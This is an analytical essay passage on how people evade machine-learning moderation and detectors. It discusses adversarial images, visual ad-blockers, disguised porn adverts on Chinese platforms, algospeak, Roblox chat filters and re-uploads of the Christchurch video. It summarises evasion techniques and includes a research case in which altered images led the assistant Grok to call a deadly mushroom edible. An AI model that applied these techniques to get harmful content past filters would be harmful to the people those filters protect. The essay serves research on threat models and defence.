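Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers appeared to follow the same standard rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image x with the correct label y, and looks for a small change δ that makes the model as wrong as possible:

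*choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε*

L measures the model's error, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers often define the size as the biggest change to any single pixel, or as the overall distance between the original and changed images.

Measures of how much an image has changed are poor guides to what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it alters so many pixel values that these measures usually count it as a large change. Spetter-Goldstein et al. (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, compared several measures with survey responses and found that none increased in step with what people could see.

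A defence can also do well under the standard rules and fail as soon as the attacker ignores them. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for a collection of handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken under those rules. They treated each digit as a stand-in for a harasser's picture, which may change in any way that leaves the person recognisable. When they altered only the background, the model got every digit wrong. When they drew a line across each image in a random direction, they needed a median of six queries to cause an error and no knowledge of the model. People could still read the digits easily. Photographs are much more complicated than digits, so the test is weak evidence of how easily a real moderation system would fail, but it shows that resistance to tiny changes need not extend to obvious ones.

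Some defences against tiny changes also make more mistakes on unaltered images. On a social platform, this could help the troll with ten pictures.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed machine-learning systems that had millions of users, with full access to how the systems worked. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they wrote that their experience confirmed Gilmer's observation, and that much less sophisticated attacks were more probable and just as hard to stop. They recommended weighing what an attacker stands to gain against the resources an attack would take, as Dalvi and colleagues had done for spam.

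This undercuts laboratory work that cites moderation as its motive but permits only tiny changes. *CaptionFool* (2026) introduces adversarial attacks with the example of someone bypassing spam filters or content moderation. It then shows that altering 7 of the 577 patches into which a model divides an image can make it produce almost any caption, with a success rate of 94–96%. The result is striking for captioning models, but someone with a banned picture to post would have no reason to stop at seven patches. A commenter on LessWrong's *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* speculates that some researchers regard invisible changes as a research problem but present them as a practical threat because they think reviewers expect it. Gilmer and colleagues didn't object to the research problem. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to devise the small-change test as a toy problem,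 hoping that its solution would carry over to harder problems, but it had not done so.

Other recent laboratory work has dropped the restriction. Yang and colleagues count evasion as successful when the moderation system passes text that human readers still recognise as harmful. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested three commercial moderation services with simple image transformations, which need no access to the model, and found all three vulnerable.

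### When the viewer is the target

Invisibility matters more when the attacker wants to deceive the person looking at the input. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that barely existed in 2018. People now ask AI assistants about pictures they see online, and assume the assistant is responding to the same picture. In one test, a post recommending mushroom foraging included a photograph of a death cap, which is deadly. After slight changes to the photograph, Grok, the assistant on X, treated the death cap as an edible oyster mushroom and endorsed the recommendation. If the changes had been obvious, the user might have distrusted the answer.

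Zhang and colleagues argue that invisibility makes this kind of harm possible. An attentive viewer could notice some of their changes, though, and they point out that an attacker may be satisfied with fooling only some people. They treat evasion of moderation as the opposite case, in which viewers should recognise the forbidden content and only the model should fail to detect it.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attacker who hides the changes for another reason. The attacker spreads harmless images, altered so that a safety filter will wrongly block them when other people use them. If those people noticed the tampering, they would stop passing the images on. But this attacker is sabotaging the filter's service to honest users, rather than getting anything forbidden past it.

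Even an attacker's intended victim may tolerate visible changes. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 470 people in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* Half judged a mix of genuine websites and ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged a mix of genuine websites and phishing pages that had evaded a machine-learning detector. The researchers had made some of the evasive pages themselves by adding small images at the bottom, inserting typing errors, making the password visible as the user typed it, or adding a background image.

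Three of the four changes deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. People noticed the fourth, typing errors, significantly more often, even though a new background alters far more of the page. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people who are trying to log in would probably notice less. The participants were better at spotting evasive pages made by criminals than ordinary phishing pages, which suggests that criminals sometimes give up some persuasiveness to get past a detector. A victim who has never seen the unaltered page can't compare the two, so the altered page only has to avoid looking suspicious.

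### Publishers and visual ad-blockers

Gilmer and colleagues allowed that someone might find a realistic setting for invisible changes. Later that year, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) said in *AdVersarial* that they had found one in ad-blocking.

Most ad-blockers used lists of web addresses and page code associated with advertisements. Publishers and advertising networks lost money when these lists worked, so they changed the code. Facebook, for example, repeatedly scrambled the code behind the word "Sponsored" but left the word on the screen unchanged. Some developers responded with ad-blockers that use computer vision to examine what the user sees, including the small AdChoices logo that marks many advertisements. They expected these to be harder to evade, because changing an advertisement's appearance could annoy users or break advertising disclosure rules.

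Publishers had a motive to evade ad-blockers before ad-blockers used machine learning to recognise images. Image recognition gave publishers a reason to alter pixels as well as code.

An ad-blocker runs on the user's own computer, so publishers can download it and study the model for as long as they like. This gives them the white-box access that people trying to evade a platform's moderation usually lack. Tramèr and colleagues used this access to attack seven detectors, testing on material from ten news websites.

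| Detector | What it detects | Missed before any attack | Success of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing, a simple perceptual hash | AdChoices logo | 3 of 41 | 100% |
| SIFT, which matches distinctive points in images | AdChoices logo with text | 0 of 17 | 100% |
| Text recognition | AdChoices logo with text | 1 of 17 | 100% |
| Neural network for locating objects | AdChoices logo within a frame of the page | 5 of 29 | 100% |
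| Neural network for classifying images | Advertisements in frames | 21 of 39 | 100% |
| Percival, built into a web browser | Large advertisements in frames | 3 of 33 | 100% |
| Neural network for locating objects | Advertisements in a screenshot of the whole page | 6 of 30 | 95–100% |

Most attacks on the four neural networks that examined frames or whole pages changed no pixel by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255. Average hashing isn't affected by changes that small, so Tramèr and colleagues evaded it by adding transparent padding, also invisible to users, around the logo.

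The whole-page detector was harder to attack because a publisher and an advertising network each control only part of the page. A publisher could still hide every advertisement from the detector by covering the page with an almost transparent layer. The same layer worked on websites that the researchers hadn't used to design it. The 95% figure is for an advertising network that applied one reusable pattern to all its advertisements on the BBC's website, although the paper's text gives 100% for this attack too.

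In another attack, one Facebook user, Jerry, hides a post by another user, Tom. Jerry uploads a slightly altered image, which appears near Tom's post. The whole-page detector uses the entire screenshot to locate advertisements, so Jerry's image can make it mark Tom's post as an advertisement. The ad-blocker then hides Tom's post from its users. Tramèr and colleagues gave an example of this attack but didn't report a success rate. Because Jerry is trying to cause a false positive, this is an attack on an honest user rather than evasion.

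### Does ad-blocking answer Gilmer?

Tramèr and colleagues replied to Gilmer directly. They argued that publishers have money at stake and full access to the model. Publishers also need to get particular advertisements through, so they can't keep trying new ones until the detector misses one, and they don't want users to notice anything. Carlini (2021) asked in a talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, whether researchers had found any real attacks yet. He credited ad-blocking for its new ideas, its real target and its assumptions about the attacker.

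Tramèr and colleagues' study gets a tick for a real target, although the whole-page detector they attacked was a substitute. It imitated Sentinel, a project that the developers of the ad-blocker Adblock Plus hadn't released, so the researchers had to train their own version. Percival was real software, and they confirmed that their attack worked inside its browser. The researchers carried out all these attacks themselves, so the study shows that publishers could evade visual ad-blockers this way and had a reason to, but not that any publisher did.

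Slides from a talk on *AdVersarial* offer a stricter test, based on whether there is an adversary, whether simpler attacks would work, and whether the attacker has access to the model. Ad-blocking clearly has an adversary with access to the model. It is less clear that simpler attacks would fail, since one of the seven detectors missed more than half of the advertisements before anyone altered them. A publisher who wants to be paid for all of them would still have a reason to disguise the rest. *A4* (2020), which also starts from publishers' lost revenue, looks at machine-learning ad-blockers that use web addresses and page structure instead of appearance. To evade those, a publisher has to keep the page working, much as a malware author has to keep a program working.

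Publishers also may not need to make their changes invisible. A user who sees an advertisement with a faint pattern across it has no clean copy for comparison, and the advertiser may still make a sale. Disclosure rules require an advertisement to be recognisable as one, which still allows some pixels to change. Publishers have strong reasons to keep the changes subtle, because people who installed an ad-blocker are already hostile to advertisements and may leave a site that looks broken. But this is a preference rather than a strict requirement, as Gilmer and colleagues had found in other cases.

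Tramèr and colleagues found a realistic attacker with good reason to make nearly invisible changes, which earlier papers had mostly failed to do. They didn't show that such changes are necessary, and their case doesn't carry over to content moderation. Visitors to a publisher's page chose the ad-blocker and want it to work, whereas many viewers of a pirated match want the platform's filter to fail, so the pirate, who also can't download that filter, doesn't need to hide the changes from them.

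## Measurements of evasion on social platforms

Some researchers have looked for altered posts in real use, made by people with motives of their own. Such posts are hard to find because software that could easily detect them would usually have blocked them already. One solution is to search for the payload, which the evader has to keep.

### Advertising images on Tieba and Weibo

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched this way for pornographic advertisements on Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese discussion forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service. Both ban pornography. Advertisers there have to keep their contact details readable and enough of the sexual content visible to attract customers.

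Their detector, Malèna, first discards any image that has neither text nor a QR code. A neural network then locates the people in the image and separates each one from the background. A second network, trained on 85,000 pornographic images and about 100,000 others, classifies each person separately, so it can still recognise a figure that an advertiser has left fairly clear for customers while covering most of the picture with noise. Malèna then submits the whole image to four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and counts it as an evasive advertisement only if at least one of them misses it.

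The researchers tested Malèna on 500 images that they had labelled by hand, half of them evasive advertisements. It flagged 233 images, 212 of them correctly, a precision of 91%. It found 212 of the 250 advertisements, a recall of 85%. In 26 of the 38 misses, the first step had failed to detect the text.

Between March and August 2018, the researchers collected about 4.04 million images from the two platforms. Malèna found 4,353 evasive advertisements among them, or roughly one image in 930. The 91% is not a reliable indication of how many of these were mistakes. In the test, Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of 250 ordinary images, and at that rate it would have flagged about 340,000 ordinary images in the crawl. Either the ordinary test images were unusually difficult or the researchers removed many errors afterwards.

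Of the 4,353 images, 35.6% passed all four existing detectors. Yahoo's did best but caught only 39.7%, and the one from Baidu, which runs Tieba, caught 35.5%. These results probably understate the detectors' performance, because Malèna had left out every altered image that all four caught. If the crawl contained another 4,353 such images, the share that passed all four would fall to about 18%. Malèna's mistakes also distort the figure, since an innocent photograph of an athlete would rightly pass all four detectors but be counted as an evasion.

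The advertisers made visible changes to their images. Nearly half the images had added noise, about a third had something covering part of the picture, and a quarter were rotated. Yuan and colleagues also looked for the almost invisible alterations common in laboratory research, and found none among the images that passed all four detectors. To check that Malèna could detect such alterations, they made 200 images containing them, and it detected 196. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' argument that someone whose customers will accept an ugly picture doesn't need to make the changes subtle.

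### What the contact details revealed

The advertisements contained web addresses, QR codes and account names for the messaging apps WeChat (245 different names) and QQ (76). Most promoted sexual products, such as videos and live-streaming apps, and others promoted gambling, drugs or virtual goods for games. One QR code, which led to a pornographic app, appeared in 669 images.

Advertisers disguised the contact details too, but left them usable. A common open-source scanner couldn't read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes, although WeChat's own scanner could. Some advertisers seem to have taken other people's pictures, erased the contact details and added their own, which suggests that advertisers were competing for the same customers.

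This is good evidence of a commercial motive, but Malèna could hardly have found evidence of any other motive, because it discards images without text or a QR code. It would therefore miss most altered pictures posted by trolls or harassers. The study shows that commercial evasion was common enough to find in the thousands, but it can't show what share of all evasion was commercial.

The largest campaign provides the clearest evidence of intent, because 1,238 of its 1,325 images were versions of the same picture with different kinds of noise, blurring, covering or colour change. It ran on Tieba from April to July 2018 and used 1,314 accounts and 1,515 discussion threads to promote at least seven sexual apps.

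The advertisements came from 3,080 Tieba accounts and 472 Weibo accounts. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the Tieba accounts, while 399 of the Weibo accounts were still active. The advertisers on Tieba evidently treated accounts as disposable. Some of the accounts were compromised, meaning that they belonged to other people. The introduction to *Stealthy Porn* gives the number of compromised accounts as 1,676, but its detailed analysis identifies only 166 on Tieba and 211 on Weibo. The smaller numbers are safer to rely on because the researchers explain how they reached them, although they could examine only the profiles of accounts that still existed.

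Yuan and colleagues also checked 80,000 images from popular tweets and found six evasive advertisements, about one in 13,000. They attribute the difference from Chinese platforms to China's stricter rules. Chinese platforms regularly remove pornography, so people who advertise with it have a reason to disguise it. This difference is what we would expect if enforcement motivates evasion, but six is a small number, and the platforms differ in many ways besides their rules.

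### Disguised words

People also alter text to get it past moderation, and several groups of researchers have catalogued these alterations. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings from real texts. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) describes a dictionary of over 2 million words and spellings, grouped by sound, that continually adds new ones from Reddit and Twitter. For *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023), annotators examined messages from four platforms, and the researchers identified 21 ways users had disguised toxic content.

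*NoisyHate* (Ye and Le, 2023) collected toxic words that users had respelled and found that the respellings misled BERT-based classifiers and Perspective API, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity. But a catalogue of spellings doesn't show how often people use them to evade moderation, because users change spellings "for various reasons", as *CRYPTEXT* notes.

Chat logs can show more about why users evade a filter, because they preserve the order of events. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces forbidden text in chat with hash signs, so the sender immediately sees what the filter has caught. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded about 2.04 million messages from 105,214 users in four popular games. The filter had masked part or all of 88,273 messages, about 4%.

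They then read 12,612 messages from 94 users whom the filter had caught at least seven times. These users often sent the same thing again with different wording or spelling, or in pieces. One user asked whether other players had a particular app, saw the name disappear, complained about the filter, and then gave hints until readers could work the name out. Odd spelling alone might be a child's mistake, but a respelling straight after a block is much less likely to be one.

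A blocked message on Roblox gives the sender instant feedback and often has little consequence, which closely matches the fifth premise of the argument from incentives. Kaushik and Hasan complain that persistent offenders could carry on. But they chose these 94 users because the filter had caught them so often, so the users' behaviour doesn't show how many people try again after a single block.

Users kept trying to get past the filter for very different reasons. Many only wanted to swear. Another user had just heard that a player was in sixth grade and asked for a phone number. When the filter masked the request, the user sent the rest in fragments.

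### How common is algospeak?

Algospeak is altered or coded wording that users adopt because they expect automated moderation to penalise the plain wording. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes it as an inversion of classical cryptography, since the writer wants people to understand the message and machines to miss it. English examples include "unalived" for "killed" and "seggs" for "sex".

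*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) reports one of the largest measurements, based on captions from 200,913 Chinese videos that summarise film plots. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao used a language model to find words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters, checked its suggestions by hand, and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms.

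About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered term. Even on the most sensitive subjects, creators usually wrote the unaltered word.

| Subject of the word | Times altered | Times left plain | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.3% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.2% |
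| Superlatives, such as "first" and "most" | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.8% |

These are minimum figures, because Zhao did not count emojis, code words or characters that creators had split or skipped. But creators have far more reason to worry about moderation with films about murder than with videos about pets, so 15% would probably be too high for Chinese video in general.

Some creators of film summaries disguise superlatives as well as violent words. China's advertising law forbids merchants to call a product "the best" or "the first", and platforms have punished merchants who did, but film summaries aren't advertisements. A vice president of Douyin said that the restriction applies only to e-commerce and that supposed lists of forbidden words are "just rumors being spread around".

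Zhao also ran a sample of captions through two commercial tools that creators use to check scripts for risky words. At least one tool flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, but the tools also flagged thousands of words that creators had left alone. If the tools reflect what platforms penalise, which they may not, creators are bad at guessing which words to alter.

Most of the alterations Zhao counted were therefore deliberate, but many may not have been evasion, because a film summary that mentions a murder may not break any rule. Creators also usually left the spoken narration unaltered, so the alterations would not hide the words from a system that transcribes speech.

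*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Two annotators read 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from Bluesky, a microblogging service, and found coded language in 44.8% of them. The researchers deliberately included many posts containing terms associated with coded language, so the figure doesn't estimate how common it is. They also counted any indirect way of expressing a sensitive meaning, whether the writer wanted to avoid moderation, be polite or amuse friends.

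Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, studied videos that might harm teenagers, for example by promoting self-harm or sexualising minors. They set up accounts that imitated teenage users on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video platforms, and hand-labelled 1,755 harmful videos recommended to those accounts. About 11% hid their subject behind euphemism, irony or cheerful framing, and 23% diluted it with irrelevant slogans, emojis or visual effects. The second category may include many choices that weren't meant to evade moderation, since teenagers often use emojis and face filters for fun.

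At least 65% of the videos used neither method, and these had reached the recommendations too. Some may have broken no rule, because the researchers' idea of harm may have been broader than a platform's policy. The rest suggest that a lot of harmful material gets through without its makers trying to hide it.

### Whether a disguise helps

Zhou and colleagues report that disguised videos were significantly more likely than undisguised ones to survive their first month online. On Kwai, about 96% of all the harmful videos found in December 2025 were still available a month later, so disguise could have made only a small difference there. It could have made a larger difference on Douyin, where 83% survived. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of far-right sounds on TikTok, similarly found that few hateful videos disappeared, even when the hatred was explicit in the audio or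 text. A disguised post may therefore survive simply because the platform removes very little.

Creators also worry about how many people see their posts, and many believe that platforms practice shadow banning, quietly showing a user's posts to fewer people. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested whether TikTok does this to one side of a political dispute. In April 2026 they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour. The accounts took opposing sides on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine.

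The difference between the sides disappeared when the researchers reduced each account to one value. When they treated all 556,946 hourly records as separate evidence, the difference had appeared to have a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰ of arising by chance. But a typical video appeared in the data 99 times, and its view count barely changed from one hour to the next, so the records were not independent. The side that had seemed suppressed also had larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic.

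This rules out moderate or large suppression based on political side among these accounts, at least on Trump and on Israel and Palestine. There were too few videos about immigration enforcement to draw a conclusion. A small effect, or a penalty on particular posts, could still exist. Ibrahim and Girmay didn't test whether coded words change a video's reach.

Ordinary changes in engagement could sustain a false belief in suppression. In a US survey, the most common way for users to diagnose their own shadow ban was to notice a drop in likes or other engagement, which 44% had done. But view counts vary a great deal even without suppression. A creator who has a bad week, starts respelling words and then has a better week will probably credit the respelling.

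Zhao found no significant link between how often creators on Douyin altered words and how many followers or likes they had. Those totals cover a creator's whole account, so the result leaves open whether altering words affects the audience for a particular video. To measure that effect, researchers would have to post matched videos with plain and altered wording, using enough videos to account for ordinary variation in views.

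Creators altered words less in videos that contained a paid advertisement, by about 1.3 percentage points, although Zhao had also expected them to be more careful there because they had more money to lose. They disguised superlatives, which the advertising law restricts, more often than in other videos posted on the same day (3.0% against 2.2%), but they disguised words about drugs and poison less than half as often. Only 498 videos had such advertisements, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, creators respond to particular rules they know about, and a larger financial stake doesn't make them more cautious in general.

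### Is everyone who alters a post an adversary?

"Adversary" fairly describes both the advertisers on Tieba and the Roblox user who asked a sixth-grader for a phone number. The advertisers knew that the platform banned their pictures and wanted the ban to fail. The Roblox user was trying to evade a rule that exists to protect children.

It also fits some people who have nothing to sell. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes communities that encourage eating disorders and use respelled terms and coded images, such as pictures of fawns that romanticise frailty. Their members may be ill themselves and looking for company. They are still evading a policy meant to prevent serious harm, even if a platform has good reason to treat them more sympathetically than a drug seller.

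A sex educator who writes "seggs" in a lesson that the rules permit wants the classifier to make the same decision as a careful human reviewer. Zhao cites interviews in which TikTok creators said they used such coded language, known as algospeak, mainly to get past moderation they considered inconsistent and biased, and to reach their audience. Their fear of moderation can be justified. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* describes the case of Evie Plumb, a sex educator who lost her TikTok account.

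Kendra Calhoun, who has studied self-censorship on TikTok, says in the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) that users of all backgrounds censor their wording, but that those who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. Many of her examples came from Black, transgender or queer creators. She adds that TikTok publishes no statistics showing whose posts it suppresses most, so outsiders can't check whether the fear matches the risk.

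Some users evade moderation because of what they fear the software does, and that fear may have no basis. *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), a BBC report published in The Star, describes people changing their behaviour in response to beliefs about algorithms, whether or not those beliefs are correct. A platform could weaken this motive by explaining its rules, but only if users believed the explanation. Many creators kept altering words after Douyin said they didn't need to.

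Researchers differ widely in how they describe users who evade moderation. Fillies and colleagues use a model in which the user is a "malicious actor" who knows about automated moderation and distorts language to escape it. In *@lgosp3@k*, erynn young presents algospeak as a form of hacking that lets users "take back some expressive agency". Each description fits some users but is misleading about others.

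Papernot's definition of an adversary covers anyone with an incentive to make an algorithm misbehave. A sex educator who respells words to avoid being blocked doesn't fit it, because the algorithm misbehaves when it blocks her. Platforms still have a practical reason to defend against her spelling, because scammers and harassers can borrow any disguise that educators make familiar, and a classifier that ignores respelled words will miss their posts. But if engineers collect respelled posts and label them all as violations, the classifier will learn to penalise people who began respelling because of its earlier mistakes. Engineers would do better to train it to recover the plain meaning and then judge the post by the policy.

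Chinese internet users developed euphemisms to get around keyword censorship long before the term "algospeak" existed, so simple lists of forbidden words were enough to make people disguise what they wrote. Someone who writes about a banned political subject in coded language is evading a policy, and is therefore an adversary in the technical sense, even if the policy is indefensible.

### What the field data leave out

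Suppose people upload 1,000 plain scam posts and 1,000 disguised ones to a platform that catches 98% of the plain posts and 70% of the disguised ones. A researcher who then searches the platform will find 20 plain posts and 300 disguised ones. Half of the uploaded posts were disguised and the platform caught most of those, but in the researcher's sample 94% of the posts are disguised and every disguise has worked.

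Every collection of posts that got through, including the 5,002 gathered for *EvoHarmBench*, leaves out the posts that were blocked. Yuan and colleagues' crawler repeatedly checked the newest Tieba posts to catch advertisements before anyone deleted them, but it couldn't collect uploads that Tieba had blocked at once. Platforms can count blocked attempts, as Facebook could with copies of the Christchurch video. Roblox is unusual because its hash signs let outsiders see that the filter has acted.

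People who stop posting about a subject leave even less evidence. Zhao found hardly any disguised versions of political leaders' names or terms for sexual minorities, and suspects that creators avoid these subjects because the penalties are too severe. A low rate of disguise can therefore mean either that people aren't worried about a rule or that they fear the penalties too much to post about the subject at all.

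Researchers also miss disguises that their tools can't recognise. Firoozfar and colleagues asked three large language models to mark the coded expressions in their 2,000 posts, and at best they missed about a third of those the annotators had found. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) records TikTok users altering speech and video as well as text, so a search of captions alone would miss some of these changes. Codes that neither the annotators nor the software recognise never enter the data.

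Finally, measuring evasion requires deciding whether an alteration was deliberate. In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, annotators judged from each message whether the writer meant to bypass moderation. This is reasonable for an elaborate disguise but much less reliable for a misspelling or popular slang. "Unalived" may have begun as a way around a filter, but a teenager who uses it now may just be copying friends. The platform could check drafts, blocked uploads and later edits to see whether a user changed the word after a rejection, but outside researchers usually have only the final post.

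## Reported cases of banned uploads that got through

Incidents sometimes come with evidence that isn't in the post itself, such as a platform's records, a lawsuit, or a forum where people discuss how to beat a filter. How much an incident proves depends on who reported it and what they could see. A platform can count the uploads it blocked, but it has a reason to blame clever opponents for the ones it missed. Journalists and campaigners see only public posts and usually go looking for failures.

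### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and the first report came 12 minutes after it ended, according to Facebook's fullest public account, Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. At the time, Facebook sped up its review of a recently ended broadcast only if someone reported it for suicide, and the person who reported this one had chosen a different category.

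Facebook's software didn't flag the Christchurch broadcast either. Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, said that a classifier needs thousands of examples and that footage of this kind was rare. Facebook also worried that a model sensitive enough to flag shootings would flag thousands of live-streamed video games, and that reviewers would miss a real attack among them. Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes an internal review from June 2019, which the former employee Frances Haugen later disclosed. According to the review, the broadcast had scored relatively low on the classifier for graphic violence, and the system could detect a violation only after five minutes. Facebook then trained the system on footage from police body cameras, the military and recreational shooting, which cut the delay to about 12 seconds.

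Neither account suggests that the gunman changed the picture to get it past the classifier, so this was an ordinary false negative rather than evasion.

Some copies of the Christchurch attack video were attempts to evade Facebook's checks. Before Facebook knew about the broadcast, a user of 8chan, a forum with very little moderation, had linked to a copy on a file-sharing site. Facebook hashed the original video to catch further copies. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after they were posted, so roughly one in five of the copies it found had got past the first check. According to Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand*, Facebook added over 800 visually distinct variants to the shared industry database. The matching software had trouble detecting some variants, including screen recordings, so Facebook added experimental software that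 compared soundtracks and could identify copies that looked quite different but sounded the same.

Rosen attributed the variants partly to a core community that worked together to re-upload versions edited to defeat detection. Many other people changed the video by accident when they filmed a television or computer with a phone, or recorded their own screen, and shared the result. Some websites re-cut the footage to attract visitors. Facebook could see far more than outsiders, including the uploads it had blocked, but Rosen didn't say how many copies came from deliberate editors or how the company had recognised them.

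The 300,000 figure therefore isn't a count of deliberate evasion. The Atlantic's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019) cites it as the number of videos that got past the filter, and describes people as outsmarting the technology. Some people did, but other copies got through because a phone camera had changed the angle and colours, and some may have been uploaded before Facebook had a matching version in its database. The 1.2 million blocked copies aren't a count of failed evasion either, since many of the people who posted them may not have tried to disguise them.

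Most uploaders probably didn't make the version they posted. There were about 1.5 million copies and over 800 variants, or up to 1,900 copies per variant on average. Many of the videos showed the same browser toolbar, which Facebook traced to the screen recording on 8chan. Anyone who downloaded and posted that recording had a version that was harder to match than the original, without having altered anything. If determined editors made only 20 of the variants, those 20 could account for anywhere from a tiny share to most of the 300,000, depending on how many other people passed them on.

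According to Rosen, the people who posted the video included supporters of the killer, people who were curious, and people who wanted to condemn the attack. Facebook banned the video in every case, even as a short clip in a news report.

YouTube also had trouble blocking copies of the New Zealand shooting video. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, described the night in a Washington Post interview, which appears in The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*. New copies arrived as often as once a second. The matching software could recognise simple variations, such as half of the video, but not animated versions or altered clips two or three seconds long. YouTube began letting software delete videos without human review, which also removed many harmless ones. It declined to say how many copies it had taken down.

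According to the Post, many uploaders added logos or watermarks, or resized the picture, to defeat YouTube's detection. But news channels also put logos on footage they broadcast, so a logo is weak evidence of intent without other information about the uploader.

### Copies that stayed online

By September 2019, Facebook had more than 900 versions of the Christchurch attack video in its database. Even so, *Six months after Christchurch shootings, videos of attack are still on Facebook* (Solon, 2019) reported that NBC News had seen more than a dozen clips of the attack on the platform, many of them online since the week it happened. Facebook's system for detecting copies had missed these clips. Another system had detected the violence in some of them, but left them up behind a warning.

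Eric Feinberg, whose company had found the clips, said his software had identified 300 to 400 versions on Facebook and Instagram in six months. The NZ Herald, to which Feinberg had sent examples, reported that uploaders had often edited the video, or hidden it within gaming footage, to defeat Facebook's filters. Feinberg could see the edits but could not tell whether the person who posted a clip had made them.

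Tech Transparency Project's *A Year Later, Christchurch Attack Videos Still on Facebook* identified eight copies of the attack video. At least one was sped up, one was in black and white, some looked like screen recordings, and some had added music. Any of these changes could have made a copy harder to match, though people may have made them for style rather than to avoid detection.

The largest outside search, described in *Digital Threat Report*, was Squire's for the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil rights organisation. Squire used software from Pex that finds copies of audio and video across more than 20 platforms, and found 12,246 copies from the day of the attack, 43% of them on Twitter. Most copies from the first few days were barely altered. Some were shorter than the original or had captions and logos like those on television news. About five years later, Squire still found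 dozens of copies on platforms such as X (formerly Twitter), many of them completely unedited.

The fact that a video stays online is poor evidence that it evaded moderation, because the platform may have reviewed it and decided to keep it. Squire's team reported 13 mass-shooting videos to X, which replied 17 days later that none had broken its rules. X removed 12 of them after the team asked for comment as journalists.

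Some later versions look very different from the original. Tell MAMA, a British organisation that monitors anti-Muslim hatred, found that a neo-Nazi account on X had posted the footage, remade in the style of a popular video game, once in 2025 and four times in 2026. The clip apparently came from a TikTok account in Brazil that turned real killings into animations. Restyling the footage this way could easily keep a perceptual hash from matching it to the original. But the people sharing these clips glorify the killer and treat the murders as a game, so they may have wanted the style for its own sake.

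### Films on YouTube

Intent is easier to see in copyright evasion, because an uploader has few reasons to degrade a film other than to avoid detection. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploads with audio and video files that copyright owners supply. An owner can block a matching video, take a share of its advertising revenue, or leave it alone.

In July 2016 a user uploaded the film *Clueless* inside a 360-degree video, a format that lets viewers look in any direction. The film filled the opening view, and viewers who turned away saw what looked like a dance studio. Gutelle (2016) found in *Movie Pirates Try To Game YouTube’s Content ID With 360-Degree Videos* that the same user had uploaded *The Last Song* in the same way. Viewers could watch the films for free, but nobody established what the uploader gained. The uploader was most likely trying to avoid YouTube's Content ID, because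 the surroundings took extra work and added nothing to the film.

It is less certain that the trick worked. *Clueless* disappeared after the comedian Adam Conover drew attention to it. Gutelle thought this might mean Content ID could still match the sound, but the publicity could also have prompted the film's removal. *The Last Song* was still online. Both known films came from one account, although VentureBeat's *Pirates using YouTube’s 360 videos to hide movies from copyright detection* refers to pirates in the plural. YouTube said it had seen no widespread abuse of the format.

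A larger investigation in 2025, by the advertising analysis firm Adalytics, found about 9,000 possible copyright violations on YouTube, with more than 250 million views in total. They included films still in cinemas, such as a copy of Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* that had over 200,000 views, according to Oman Observer's *YouTube pirates cashing in on Hollywood’s Blockbusters*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Some uploaders had cropped or mirrored the picture, and some had added unrelated footage after the end of the film. Others posted the film unaltered and took it down the same day, after it had attracted viewers but before anyone caught it.

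The firm also found live college football that zoomed in and out of focus, or blurred and changed colour, every five minutes or so. AdExchanger's *Why Advertisers Can’t Figure Out If They’re Monetizing Illicit Content On YouTube* says this was "apparently" a way to evade detection. The streams closely resemble the pirated boxing match that Gilmer and colleagues imagined in 2018. Many of the accounts had thousands of subscribers but few or no listed videos, which suggests viewers were following them for the next stream and would put up with the blurring.

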